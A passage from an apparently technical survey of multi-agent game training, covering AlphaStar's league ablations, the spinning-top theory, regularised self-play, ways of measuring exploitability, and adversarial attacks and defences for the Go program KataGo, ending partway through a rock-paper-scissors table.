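The difference grows with the size of the set. Suppose a learner wins 95% of its games against each of 99 stored players and loses every game to one exploiter. Its average win rate is 94%, and with equal shares it meets the exploiter in only 1% of games, so training might not fix the weakness. With (1 − w)², it meets the exploiter in 80% of games until it learns a defence. Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst case instead of the average. That worst case covers only stored players, so the rule depends on the exploiters having found the learner's weaknesses.

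### What the ablations measured

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's parts in a smaller setting, with one map, one race and ten billion training steps. They used Elo ratings to measure the main agents' playing strength against a fixed group of test opponents. They also compared whole leagues by relative population performance, which is the share of games one league wins against another when both mix their agents optimally.

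| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three kinds | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped by similar amounts. The paper uses the last column as a measure of exploitability, but it covers only opponents from the leagues, so it can miss a weakness that none of their players exploits. The Elo test also slightly favours the full league, because its opponents include 20 league exploiters from the original full-scale training.

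A second set of tests used only main agents and varied how they chose their opponents. The last column gives the agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions it did worst against, averaged over training:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised by win rate | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
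| Half latest version, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play comes within 21 Elo points of the best mixture of self-play and training against past versions, so adding past versions barely improves the rating. But the self-play agent lost more than half of its games against at least one earlier version of itself, a problem its Elo rating doesn't show. Training only against past versions avoids such losses but produces a much weaker player for the same amount of training. This trade-off is the best published reason for mixing the two.

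The full system reached Grandmaster, StarCraft's highest rank, with all three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study it over repeated games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation doesn't directly measure how exploitable the system is.

### Spinning tops

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes an explanation for why a few hundred stored players can be enough in a game with as many strategies as StarCraft. In its account, the games people enjoy have few very bad strategies and few very good ones, but huge numbers of middling strategies that beat one another in cycles. Drawn with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width, such a game looks like a spinning top.

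The middle is wide because a strategy can use its early moves to identify itself. Suppose two Go players each place stones only on their own half of the board, in an order that spells out a code number. Each then looks up in a shared table which of them should win, and the designated loser throws the game. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses. Each half of the board can encode about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Tic-tac-toe can encode 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. A set of opponents covering all the middling strategies would have to include ones like these, even though nobody would play this way.

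The result about set size uses an idealised version of the spinning top called a layered game of skill. This is a symmetric two-player zero-sum game whose pure strategies divide into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so all cycles stay within a layer. From the highest layer down, the layers grow until the widest and then shrink. The learner keeps a fixed number of strategies and at each step replaces one of them with a new strategy that beats every stored one. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the learner keeps moving up if its set is at least as large as the layer of its strongest member. If all its members are below the widest layer, this guarantee requires a set at least as large as the widest layer.

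For example, a game might have one unbeatable strategy, Ace, in the top layer, Rock, Paper and Scissors in the middle, and two strategies that lose to all of these at the bottom. A learner that stores only its latest strategy can cycle forever from Rock to Paper to Scissors, because each beats the one before. If it stores all three, only Ace beats the whole set, so the learner has to move to the top layer. Storing just Rock and Paper would also work, since Scissors loses to Rock, so the stated size is sufficient but not always necessary.

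The proposition needs one more condition, because it allows the learner to replace any stored strategy. If the set is Rock and the two hopeless strategies, and the learner always discards the strongest member, it will swap Rock for Paper, Paper for Scissors and Scissors for Rock forever, even though the set has the required three members. The proposition holds if the learner discards the oldest member instead, as Czarnecki and colleagues do in their experiments.

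A learner can reach the top layer and still be exploitable. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has only one layer. A learner that stores all three strategies has no higher layer to reach, but it still has to mix them to avoid being exploited.

Real games don't divide into perfect layers, so the paper also proves a version that doesn't require them. It finds an equilibrium of the whole game, takes the strategies used in that equilibrium as the top cluster, removes them, and repeats with the rest. If the stored set contains a complete cluster, any new strategy that beats every stored one must belong to a higher cluster. This is because a cluster's equilibrium mixture at least breaks even against every strategy in its own cluster and below, so none of those strategies can beat all of the cluster's members.

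### How well real games fit

Czarnecki and colleagues found the spinning-top shape in all nine games they examined, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, small versions of Go, Hex and Quoridor, and StarCraft II. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ pure strategies that behave differently, so they had to sample. For each board game, they built about 1,000 players from standard search programs by varying the search depth and random seed, and added some that tried to lose.

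They then simulated learning on the resulting payoff tables. The learner started with a set of the k weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the set on average. With small sets, the learner cycled. Above some critical size that varied by game, it reached the strongest players in almost every experiment.

The experiments support the general idea better than the exact theorem, because beating a set of opponents on average is easier than beating every one of them. The sampling may also have helped create the spinning-top shape, since players that lose on purpose fill in its bottom. The StarCraft players came from AlphaStar's league, where each generation had trained to beat the previous ones, and the paper warns that the result describes that league more than the game.

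The prediction that better players need fewer opponents applies to Go and Connect Four, but not to some of the games in which researchers measure portfolios most carefully. In Blotto, the clusters keep growing as players get stronger, because a strong player must randomise over every rearrangement of her coins. Kuhn poker showed a similar pattern, so there is no reason to expect the prediction to hold in poker.

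Developers can't use the theory to set the number of opponents, because finding the width of a layer would require going through the whole game. The theory does explain why a good starting point helps so much. A learner that starts from human play begins above the widest part of the spinning top, so it never has to cover the cycles below.

### Making exploiters cheaper

A league uses much of its computation to train agents that will never play in public. In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) report that AlphaStar's training used around 500,000 CPUs for 44 days. Tencent's TLeague got comparable results with a smaller network and about 13,000 CPUs, but took 57 days. Exploiters also take longer to train as the main agent improves, and the rest of the league has to wait for them.

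Running a league at a smaller scale can reduce the variety of its strategies. *TStarBot-X* (2020) copied AlphaStar's arrangement with one main agent and four exploiters, generating games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. The agent kept getting stronger, but within five days the league's strategies had very limited variety.

Bairamian and colleagues, most of them at the game company Ubisoft, speed up exploiters by letting them see the main agent's own opinion of the position. An ordinary exploiter learns only at the end whether it has won. Theirs receives, after each move,

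r − αγ × max over a of Q(s′, a).

Here r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the position the main agent now faces, and Q is the main agent's estimate of how well it will do after each action a. The constant γ is a discount close to 1, and α sets the weight of the estimate. The exploiter is rewarded immediately when a move leads to a position where the main agent's estimate is low. The paper suggests shifting the extra term so that it is never positive, since an exploiter could otherwise collect reward by cycling through the same positions instead of winning.

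In tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, this exploiter learned much faster than a standard one given the same computing time. It also did better in the Atari game *Boxing* and in *For Honor*, a commercial fighting game. However, relying too much on the opponent's estimate can hurt performance. In one test, an exploiter that copied the estimate with its sign reversed did well in tic-tac-toe, where the opponent's evaluation was perfect. But in Connect Four, where the opponent looked only three moves ahead, it ended up with an average score of about −0.75, close to losing every game.

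The extra signal steers the exploiter away from positions that the main agent wrongly evaluates as winning for itself, which is where the most valuable exploits lie. The experiments used small values of α, from 0.1 to 0.005, so that the real result could outweigh a wrong estimate.

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent gave each exploiter a goal instead of leaving it to find its own. They report that these exploiters were much better at spotting weaknesses in the main agent and in the league as a whole. In 2026, Liu and colleagues replaced PSRO's ever-growing set of strategies with a window that holds a limited number. Their method had significantly lower exploitability than earlier methods that also do without PSRO's evaluation games. This result fits the spinning-top picture, in which a learner needs only enough recent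 opponents to cover the cycles at its present level.

### How regularisation stops the cycling

Stored opponents cure cycling by reminding the learner of what it used to face. Another cure changes the learning rule and stores no opponents at all. Magnetic mirror descent, a method from 2023, is the clearest example. At each step it picks the strategy π that maximises

expected payoff − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, current strategy).

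KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The last term limits the size of each step, with η as the step size. The middle term is new, and pulls the strategy towards a fixed reference ρ with strength α. If ρ is the uniform mixture, this pull acts much like the entropy bonus that many learning programs use to reward randomness.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors learner trains against its own current strategy, which leans slightly towards Rock. Paper now earns more, so the learner shifts towards Paper, then towards Scissors, and so on around the uniform mixture. Without the pull, and with η = 0.1, a small deviation from that mixture also grows by about 0.17% per update and is five times as large after 1,000 updates. A pull of strength α = 0.1 shrinks the deviation by about 1% per update, which more than cancels the growth, and after 1,000 updates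 the deviation is about 4,000 times smaller than at the start. The learner therefore spirals in to the equilibrium without training against old versions of itself, and its final strategy can be used without averaging over its history, as fictitious play requires.

Rock-paper-scissors flatters the method, because its equilibrium happens to be uniform. In the version with doubled stakes for Scissors, a pull towards uniform play leaves the learner somewhere between the uniform mixture and the 40/40/20 equilibrium:

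| Strength of the pull (α) | Where the learner settles (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43%, 31%, 27% | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 41%, 39%, 20% | 0.02 |

A weaker pull gives a better final strategy, but it damps the cycles more slowly and needs smaller steps. Another option is to move the reference. If the learner settles with α = 1, adopts the result as its new reference and starts again, its exploitability falls from 0.23 to about 0.08, and further rounds bring it closer to 0. When the learner settles exactly on its reference, the pull no longer has any effect, so the strategy must be an equilibrium.

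R-NaD works this way, and DeepMind used it to train DeepNash, its program for the board game Stratego. Stratego players hide the identities of all their pieces, so the game has far more hidden information than poker. DeepNash is the best-known evidence that regularised self-play can handle a very large game without a league. But its developers could evaluate it only through matches and approximate measures, so nobody knows how exploitable it is. *NashPG* (2025) applies the same moving-reference idea to standard policy-gradient learning, which adjusts a network to make successful actions more likely.

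*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that regularised policy gradients reach an approximate equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the number of states. This bound gives little practical assurance for Stratego, because the number of states is astronomical.

### Seven thousand training runs

If regularisation is enough, developers may not need a stored set of opponents. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this so far in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They suspected that ordinary policy-gradient methods had a poor reputation in hidden-information games only because researchers had used them with the wrong settings.

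Earlier comparisons mostly measured exploitability in Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets, or relied on match results in larger games. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with millions of information sets. The games are Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex with the opponent's moves hidden. In the "abrupt" version of each, a player who tries to take an occupied cell loses the turn.

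They compared seven methods:

- Three generic policy-gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent, PPO (the method that trained OpenAI Five) and PPG.
- R-NaD.
- NFSP, which is based on fictitious play.
- PSRO, which is based on double oracle.
- ESCHER, which is based on counterfactual regret minimisation.

The experiments tested 50 random settings for each method in each game, with three random seeds per setting, for 5,250 runs in total. The five best settings for each method and game were then rerun with ten new seeds each, which added 1,750 runs. Every run lasted ten million steps.

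The generic policy-gradient methods performed best, and did about equally well. ESCHER wasn't competitive in any game. PSRO did poorly in most of them, although it sometimes found an equilibrium of ordinary hidden-move Hex. NFSP and R-NaD matched the policy-gradient methods in a few cases but usually did worse. Matches between the trained agents gave nearly the same ranking.

Default settings seem to explain the poor reputation of policy-gradient methods. These methods did best on average with an entropy bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. A researcher who ran PPO with those defaults would have had too little regularisation to stop the cycling.

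The same paper has evidence that learning from stored strategies can be slow even when every response is perfect. It ran exact, non-learning solvers on the four board games for 512 iterations each, with these exploitabilities:

| Game | Information sets | Fictitious play | Best regret-minimisation variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-move Hex | 6.1 million | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Abrupt hidden-move Hex | 27.3 million | 0.193 | 0.0006 |
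| Hidden-move tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.102 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt hidden-move tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.287 | 0.0004 |

Fictitious play succeeded only in the game where the first player has a winning plan that needs no randomness. In the other games, after 512 perfect responses, it was still hundreds of times as exploitable as the best regret-based solver. A learning program would need a whole training run to find each response.

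Even the winning methods were not close to equilibrium. After ten million steps, magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in hidden-move tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Hex, where a win is worth 1. The comparison shows which methods learn fastest in a small number of training steps, but not which would be least exploitable after much longer training.

### What the comparison leaves open

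The ten-million-step budget probably hurt PSRO most, because PSRO has to divide its steps among many responses. With 50 responses, each would get only 200,000 steps. A larger budget might have changed the results, since Rudolph and colleagues saw signs in preliminary runs that every method keeps improving past ten million steps.

They acknowledge other limits. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only the original versions of PSRO and NFSP, which have dozens of later variants. Better settings for those methods may exist outside the range they searched. They present the superiority of policy gradients as a hypothesis with evidence in its favour, and invite other researchers to test it with their software.

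Tests of the newer population methods haven't settled the question. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Global PSRO on any of the five larger games, and their version of Liar's Dice gave each player a single three-sided die. The obvious next experiment would be to compare Global PSRO with a well-tuned PPO on those five games.

Researchers who favour regularised self-play raise a different objection. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind demand little exploration, because the games are short and random play soon finds wins. In StarCraft, by contrast, an agent that has learned to fight on the ground would have to take thousands of correct steps before aircraft became useful. The paper introduces longer games in which exact exploitability is still quick to compute, and finds that regularised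 policy gradients can reach low exploitability in them if training games start from positions taken from existing data. Starting mid-game can bias the equilibrium agents learn, presumably because it changes what each player should believe about the hidden information. The paper offers a partial fix for this bias.

AlphaStar also needed outside data and used regularisation. Throughout training, its agents were penalised for straying from the network that imitated human play, which served as a reference much like ρ. In the ablations without exploiters, agents that used no human data reached an Elo of only 149. Starting from the human-imitating network raised this to 1,020, adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and rewarding the agents for following human build orders raised it to 1,540. The penalty alone therefore added 380 points, compared with 284 for both kinds of exploiter together. By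 these figures, the human games and the penalty contributed at least as much as the league to AlphaStar's success, which is often cited as evidence for leagues.

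## Measuring exploitability in games too large to solve

Nobody knows how exploitable AlphaStar is, because finding out would require computing the best reply to it among all possible ways of playing StarCraft. A program can compute the best reply exactly in smaller games, but in larger ones researchers build or train an attacker and measure how much it wins.

### The exact computation

Once the player's strategy is fixed, her moves become chance events with known probabilities, and only the opponent has decisions left to make. A program can find his best response in one pass, working backwards from the end of the game:

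1. For each of the opponent's information sets, it works out how likely each hidden situation is, given the deal and the player's strategy.
2. At his last decisions, it averages the payoff of each action over those situations and keeps the best action.
3. It moves back to the decisions before those, using the values it has just found, until it reaches the start.

A second pass with the roles reversed gives the other player's loss.

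In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player always bets with the 3, never bets with the 2, and bets with the 1 half the time. The second player holds the 2 and faces a bet. The first player's card is twice as likely to be the 3 as the 1, so matching the bet earns him 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 2 = −2/3 on average. Passing loses 1, so he should match. If she bet with the 1 only a quarter of the time, matching would lose 6/5 on average and he should pass. He has to choose one action for both of her possible cards, so the program averages over them before it picks.

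The time needed to compute a best response grows with the size of the game. Timbers and colleagues computed one in Leduc poker in 30 microseconds. *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation* (Davis, 2015) reports that the computation takes 76 days of processor time in two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, even with recent shortcuts. In no-limit hold'em, the computation is infeasible.

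The five benchmark games that Rudolph and colleagues released lie between Leduc and hold'em in size. Four are board games with 19 to 29 billion states each, far too many to store a table of payoffs, so the software generates payoffs as needed and keeps each strategy in a compact form. It also splits the work among processor threads after the first two moves, which can be played in 81 ways. In Liar's Dice, the fifth game, players roll all the dice at the start and make every bid in public, so the software can handle all the hidden rolls together for each sequence of bids. One evaluation takes about 30 to 90 seconds.

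Rudolph and colleagues argue that small games test the wrong skill. A program does well in Leduc by learning precise probabilities for a few situations that recur, whereas in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen.

### Local best response in poker

For no-limit hold'em, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a cheap attacker called local best response. It looks one action ahead and assumes that both players will then check or call until the end of the hand. It needs permission to query the strategy of the program under test, and it works as follows:

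1. At the start of a hand, it treats all the private hands that the program could hold as equally likely. There are 1,326 two-card hands, less those that clash with the attacker's own cards.
2. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, then rescales.
3. On its own turn, it computes w, its chance of winning if nobody bets again.
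4. For each bet size it considers, it computes f, the chance that the program folds, and w′, the attacker's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold.
5. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no action has a positive value.

If c is the number of chips needed to call, the values are

call: w × pot − (1 − w) × c

bet b: f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (c + b)].

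Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, there is nothing to call, and the attacker has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4 chips. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold 60% of the time, and the attacker has a 25% chance of winning when it calls, betting is worth 6 + 0.4 × (5 − 7.5) = 5 chips, so the attacker bets.

The attacker plays by the rules of the game, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability. Lisý and Bowling ran it against programs from the annual computer poker competition, and against one that tells every combination of cards apart but plans only for pot-sized and all-in bets. The attacker's winnings, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, were:

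| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 | All cards, few bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call only | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750. Each of the three competition programs can lose more than four times as much, although the margin in every match between the top three programs of 2016 was less than 24. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but Act1 lost less to the attacker.

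In the table, the local attacker did much worse against all three competition programs when it could use its 56 bet sizes from the first round, whereas a true best response never does worse with more options. The attacker bets heavily as soon as a bet looks profitable, before it has learned much about the other hand. Against a program that always calls, a best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand by waiting until all the cards are dealt and going all-in with the better half of its hands. The local attacker won 34 when it could bet from the start and 49 when it had to wait until the last two rounds.

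The last column shows most clearly that a program can be exploitable even when an attacker loses to it. With pot-sized and all-in bets, the attacker lost 536 per hand, but an exact computation found that a best response using the same bets would win 90. Once the attacker could use bet sizes the program hadn't planned for, it won 2,403.

### Training an attacker

Timbers and colleagues use a learned attacker instead of the poker rules of thumb. It combines a neural network with the kind of tree search that AlphaZero uses. Before each simulated line of play, the attacker samples the opponent's hidden cards with the correct probabilities, given the opponent's strategy and actions so far. The network learns from the search results and the game outcomes.

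In small games, the learned attacker comes close to the exact answer. For the Leduc agent whose match results had looked mild, it found 4.46 of the exact NashConv of 4.78. But this took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the exact computation, so a learned attacker makes sense only where exact computation is impossible.

In two-player hold'em, neither attacker was always better. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker found 99% of the exploitability and local best response found 65%. Against a player who always calls, the learned attacker found 69% and local best response found 99%, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is exactly right for that player. Since both figures are lower bounds, a tester can run both attackers and keep the higher result.

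A failed attack does not prove that a program is hard to exploit, as chess results from Timbers and colleagues show. They trained their own version of AlphaZero and attacked copies saved at different stages of training. The attacker learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 training batches, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. Those later copies were still beatable, since even the finished program could not beat the ordinary chess program Stockfish above its level 5. The researchers think the attacker never won a game against them by chance and so had nothing to learn from.

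The amount of training an attacker needs also shows how hard a weakness is to find, which exploitability doesn't measure.

### Estimating the exploitability of a population

To estimate population exploitability, Zhang and colleagues adjust the mixture of stored strategies and the attacker together:

1. Start with some mixture of the stored strategies.
2. Train an attacking network briefly against it.
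3. Play games to see how each stored strategy does against the network, and shift weight towards those that do best.
4. Repeat, continuing to train the same network, because the mixture changes only a little each time.
5. Report what the network earns against the final mixture.

Suppose the population is {Rock, Paper} and the mixture starts with equal weight on each. The network learns Paper, so weight moves from Rock to Paper. When Paper's share passes two thirds, Scissors becomes the better attack and weight moves back toward Rock. The process settles near one third Rock and two thirds Paper, where the network earns 1/3, the correct value. But if the network never discovers Scissors, all the weight moves to Paper and the estimate falls to 0. If the procedure stops before it has found a good mixture, the estimate is too high.

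A developer can also use such an estimate as a training target. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, do this for games with continuous choices, such as amounts of money. In these games, a small change in the player's strategy can change the best reply completely, so a single attacker has to relearn its reply each time. One of their methods trains a network that takes the player's strategy as input and returns a reply. The other keeps ten candidate replies per player and trains the player against whichever currently does best. In some games one reply outperformed the others, which then stopped learning, so Martin and Sandholm train every reply but give the better ones more weight. The ten replies are a small opponent set, and a reply outside the set could still exploit the player.

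### The attack on KataGo

The best-known use of a trained attacker is against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned through self-play, like AlphaZero, and searches before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but not look inside it. The attacker learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network during search to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it started to win.

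The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often rates its chance of winning above 99% until one move before the capture. The attacker's training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's, and its results against the unpatched program were:

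| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour to choose a move on high-end home hardware.

The attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This cycle fits poorly with the spinning-top picture of games, in which cycles shrink as players get stronger.

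Other superhuman programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

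### Three defences and their new attackers

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by attacking rings.

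*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The first, KataGo's own, had by then run for more than twice as long. A retrained ring attacker still won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the network of December 2023. At 65,536 visits it won 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. A second attacker used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. After Wu added positions from both attacks to the training, a third attacker beat the May 2024 network with a larger ring.

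The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. This resembles double oracle, but with a long training run instead of an exact response at each step. The final defender lost only a few percent of games to the earlier attackers. But the attacker from the last round won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separately trained attacker, which had never played the intermediate defenders, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

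The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top humans, but a retrained attacker beat it 78% of the time. Even the original attacker, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program whose only opponent chooses moves exactly as it does may never explore positions with large rings.

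| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% | – |

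KataGo has continued to improve, and in April 2026 the project announced a new, very strong large network and began using it in its training run. Tseng and colleagues' tests stop at the May 2024 network, so they don't show whether newer networks are still vulnerable to ring attacks.

### What a win rate proves about exploitability

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the attacker plays each colour equally often, a 97.3% win rate means the defender's average exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95. A 56% win rate gives a lower bound of only 0.12, and a 42% win rate gives no useful bound, because an exact copy of the defender would win half the games. By this measure, the defences seem to have helped a great deal.

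But exploitability is as poor a guide here as in chess, because one obscure weakness can make a strong program highly exploitable. The 42% is alarming because the attacker wins with a strategy that humans can easily counter. Tseng and colleagues therefore judge a defence by three other standards: whether the program avoids blunders that humans wouldn't make, how much computation an attacker needs for its training, and whether extra search during play removes the weakness.

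By the last two standards, the defences did help. At high visits, the separately trained attacker stalled against the nine-round defender, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo. Wang and colleagues also found that attackers needed more computation to gain each percentage point of win rate against a defended network.

### Training against attacks that are already known

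Adding a known attack to the training games easily protects a program against that attack, but not against close variants of it. The rings in the nine-round experiment differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Humans could handle all of them about equally well, but the defenders had to learn each variant separately. In terms of approximate dominance, the known attacks were poor substitutes for the ones left out.

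A longer list of attacks may not be enough. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, pointed out that there are combinatorially many kinds of ring fight. Once an attacker finds one kind that works, training does little to push it toward a second, so each training run adds only one more example to the list.

Tseng and colleagues still think that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. The obstacle is the computation needed to find them. In their arms race, the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders. They suggest generating attacks with less computation, or using methods such as PSRO and DeepNash's regularised self-play that might discover the ring attack during ordinary training. They did not test either method on Go.

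### The case against relying on exploitability alone

Even an exact exploitability figure can be a poor predictor of match results, and Davis collects evidence of this from poker. Waugh had many Leduc poker strategies play one another, each computed from a different simplified version of the game. The correlation between exploitability and rank was only 0.15 when he ranked the strategies by average winnings, and 0.30 when he ranked them by repeatedly removing the biggest loser. The winner of one event in the 2010 computer poker competition was more exploitable than three of the programs it defeated.

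Davis attributes this to exploitability measuring only a player's worst possible loss. In hold'em with fixed bet sizes, always raising is almost five times as exploitable as always folding. But a player who always folds suffers her worst possible loss against nearly everyone, while one who always raises suffers hers only against an opponent who plays each hand exactly right. Training to minimise exploitability can also make a program too cautious. One method that does this within a simplified version of poker produces strategies that lose to the ordinary equilibrium of that simplified game.

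Match results and exploitability agreed much more closely in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison than in Waugh's, probably because some of the learning methods Rudolph and colleagues tested were far weaker than others. Waugh compared strategies of a similar kind, so small differences in style could determine their ranking.

Waugh proposed restricting the attacker to strategies that belong to some equilibrium. This raised the correlations to 0.84 and 0.87, but computing the score is at least as hard as solving the game. Davis generalises the idea with "pretty-good responses". A rule f for choosing the attacker's reply is a pretty-good response if, against any strategy σ, the reply f(σ) earns at least as much as f(σ′), the reply to any other strategy σ′.

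Davis proves that every such rule amounts to picking the best reply from some fixed set. The score is an ordinary match result if the set holds one strategy, and exploitability if it holds every strategy. A set between these extremes is an opponent set used for testing instead of training. For example, a player who chooses Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 1/4, but an attacker limited to Rock and Scissors can at best break even. Scores against attackers of increasing strength show both how much a strategy can lose and how much skill it takes to exploit it.

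The measures suit different purposes:

| Measure | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact exploitability | Guarantees, and comparing methods on games small enough to compute | Ignores how hard the worst case is to find |
| Local best response | A quick check that a poker program has large weaknesses | Misses weaknesses that take planning to exploit |
| Trained attacker | Finding particular weaknesses in large games and what they cost to find | Failure may mean only that the training failed |
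| Population estimate | Comparing sets of stored strategies | Can be too low or too high |
| Limited attackers | Judging how hard a strategy is to exploit | Depends on the chosen set |
| Matches against varied opponents | Predicting results against similar opponents | Misses weaknesses that none of them exploits |

How much the worst case matters depends on whether opponents can find it. Davis argues that opponents are unlikely to learn a perfect counter to a strategy its owner keeps private. KataGo's history partly supports him. Go players had used the program since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before their attack. But a single trained attacker found the ring attack, and human players have since used it against several other programs, including Tencent's closed-source FineArt.

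## Exploiting weak opponents without becoming exploitable

A player that only minimises exploitability wins little from weak opponents. A developer who expects weak opponents can train the player against strategies like theirs, but the player may then lose heavily to anyone who plays differently.

### The restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. It starts from a model, a fixed strategy that the developer expects the opponent to use. In each game, the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play however he likes. The player can't tell which is happening. The restricted Nash response is the player's strategy in an equilibrium of this modified game. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

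The free opponent always chooses the reply that hurts her most. Measured from the original game's value, her score in the modified game is therefore

p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability,

where gain is how much more than the game's value she earns against the model. She maximises this score, so no strategy with the same exploitability or less can gain more from the model. If one did, it would have a higher score than hers.

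McCracken and Bowling had earlier proposed setting a limit on exploitability and maximising winnings within it. Their method took too much computation for anything beyond rock-paper-scissors. The restricted Nash response needs only an ordinary equilibrium solver, such as CFR.

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) also points out that the player's exploitability is at most gain × p/(1 − p), because she could always play an equilibrium strategy and score at least 0. At p = 1/2, for example, her exploitability is at most her gain against the model.

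### A worked example with always-Rock

If the model always plays Rock, the player learns one of three strategies:

| Probability of the model (p) | Strategy (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
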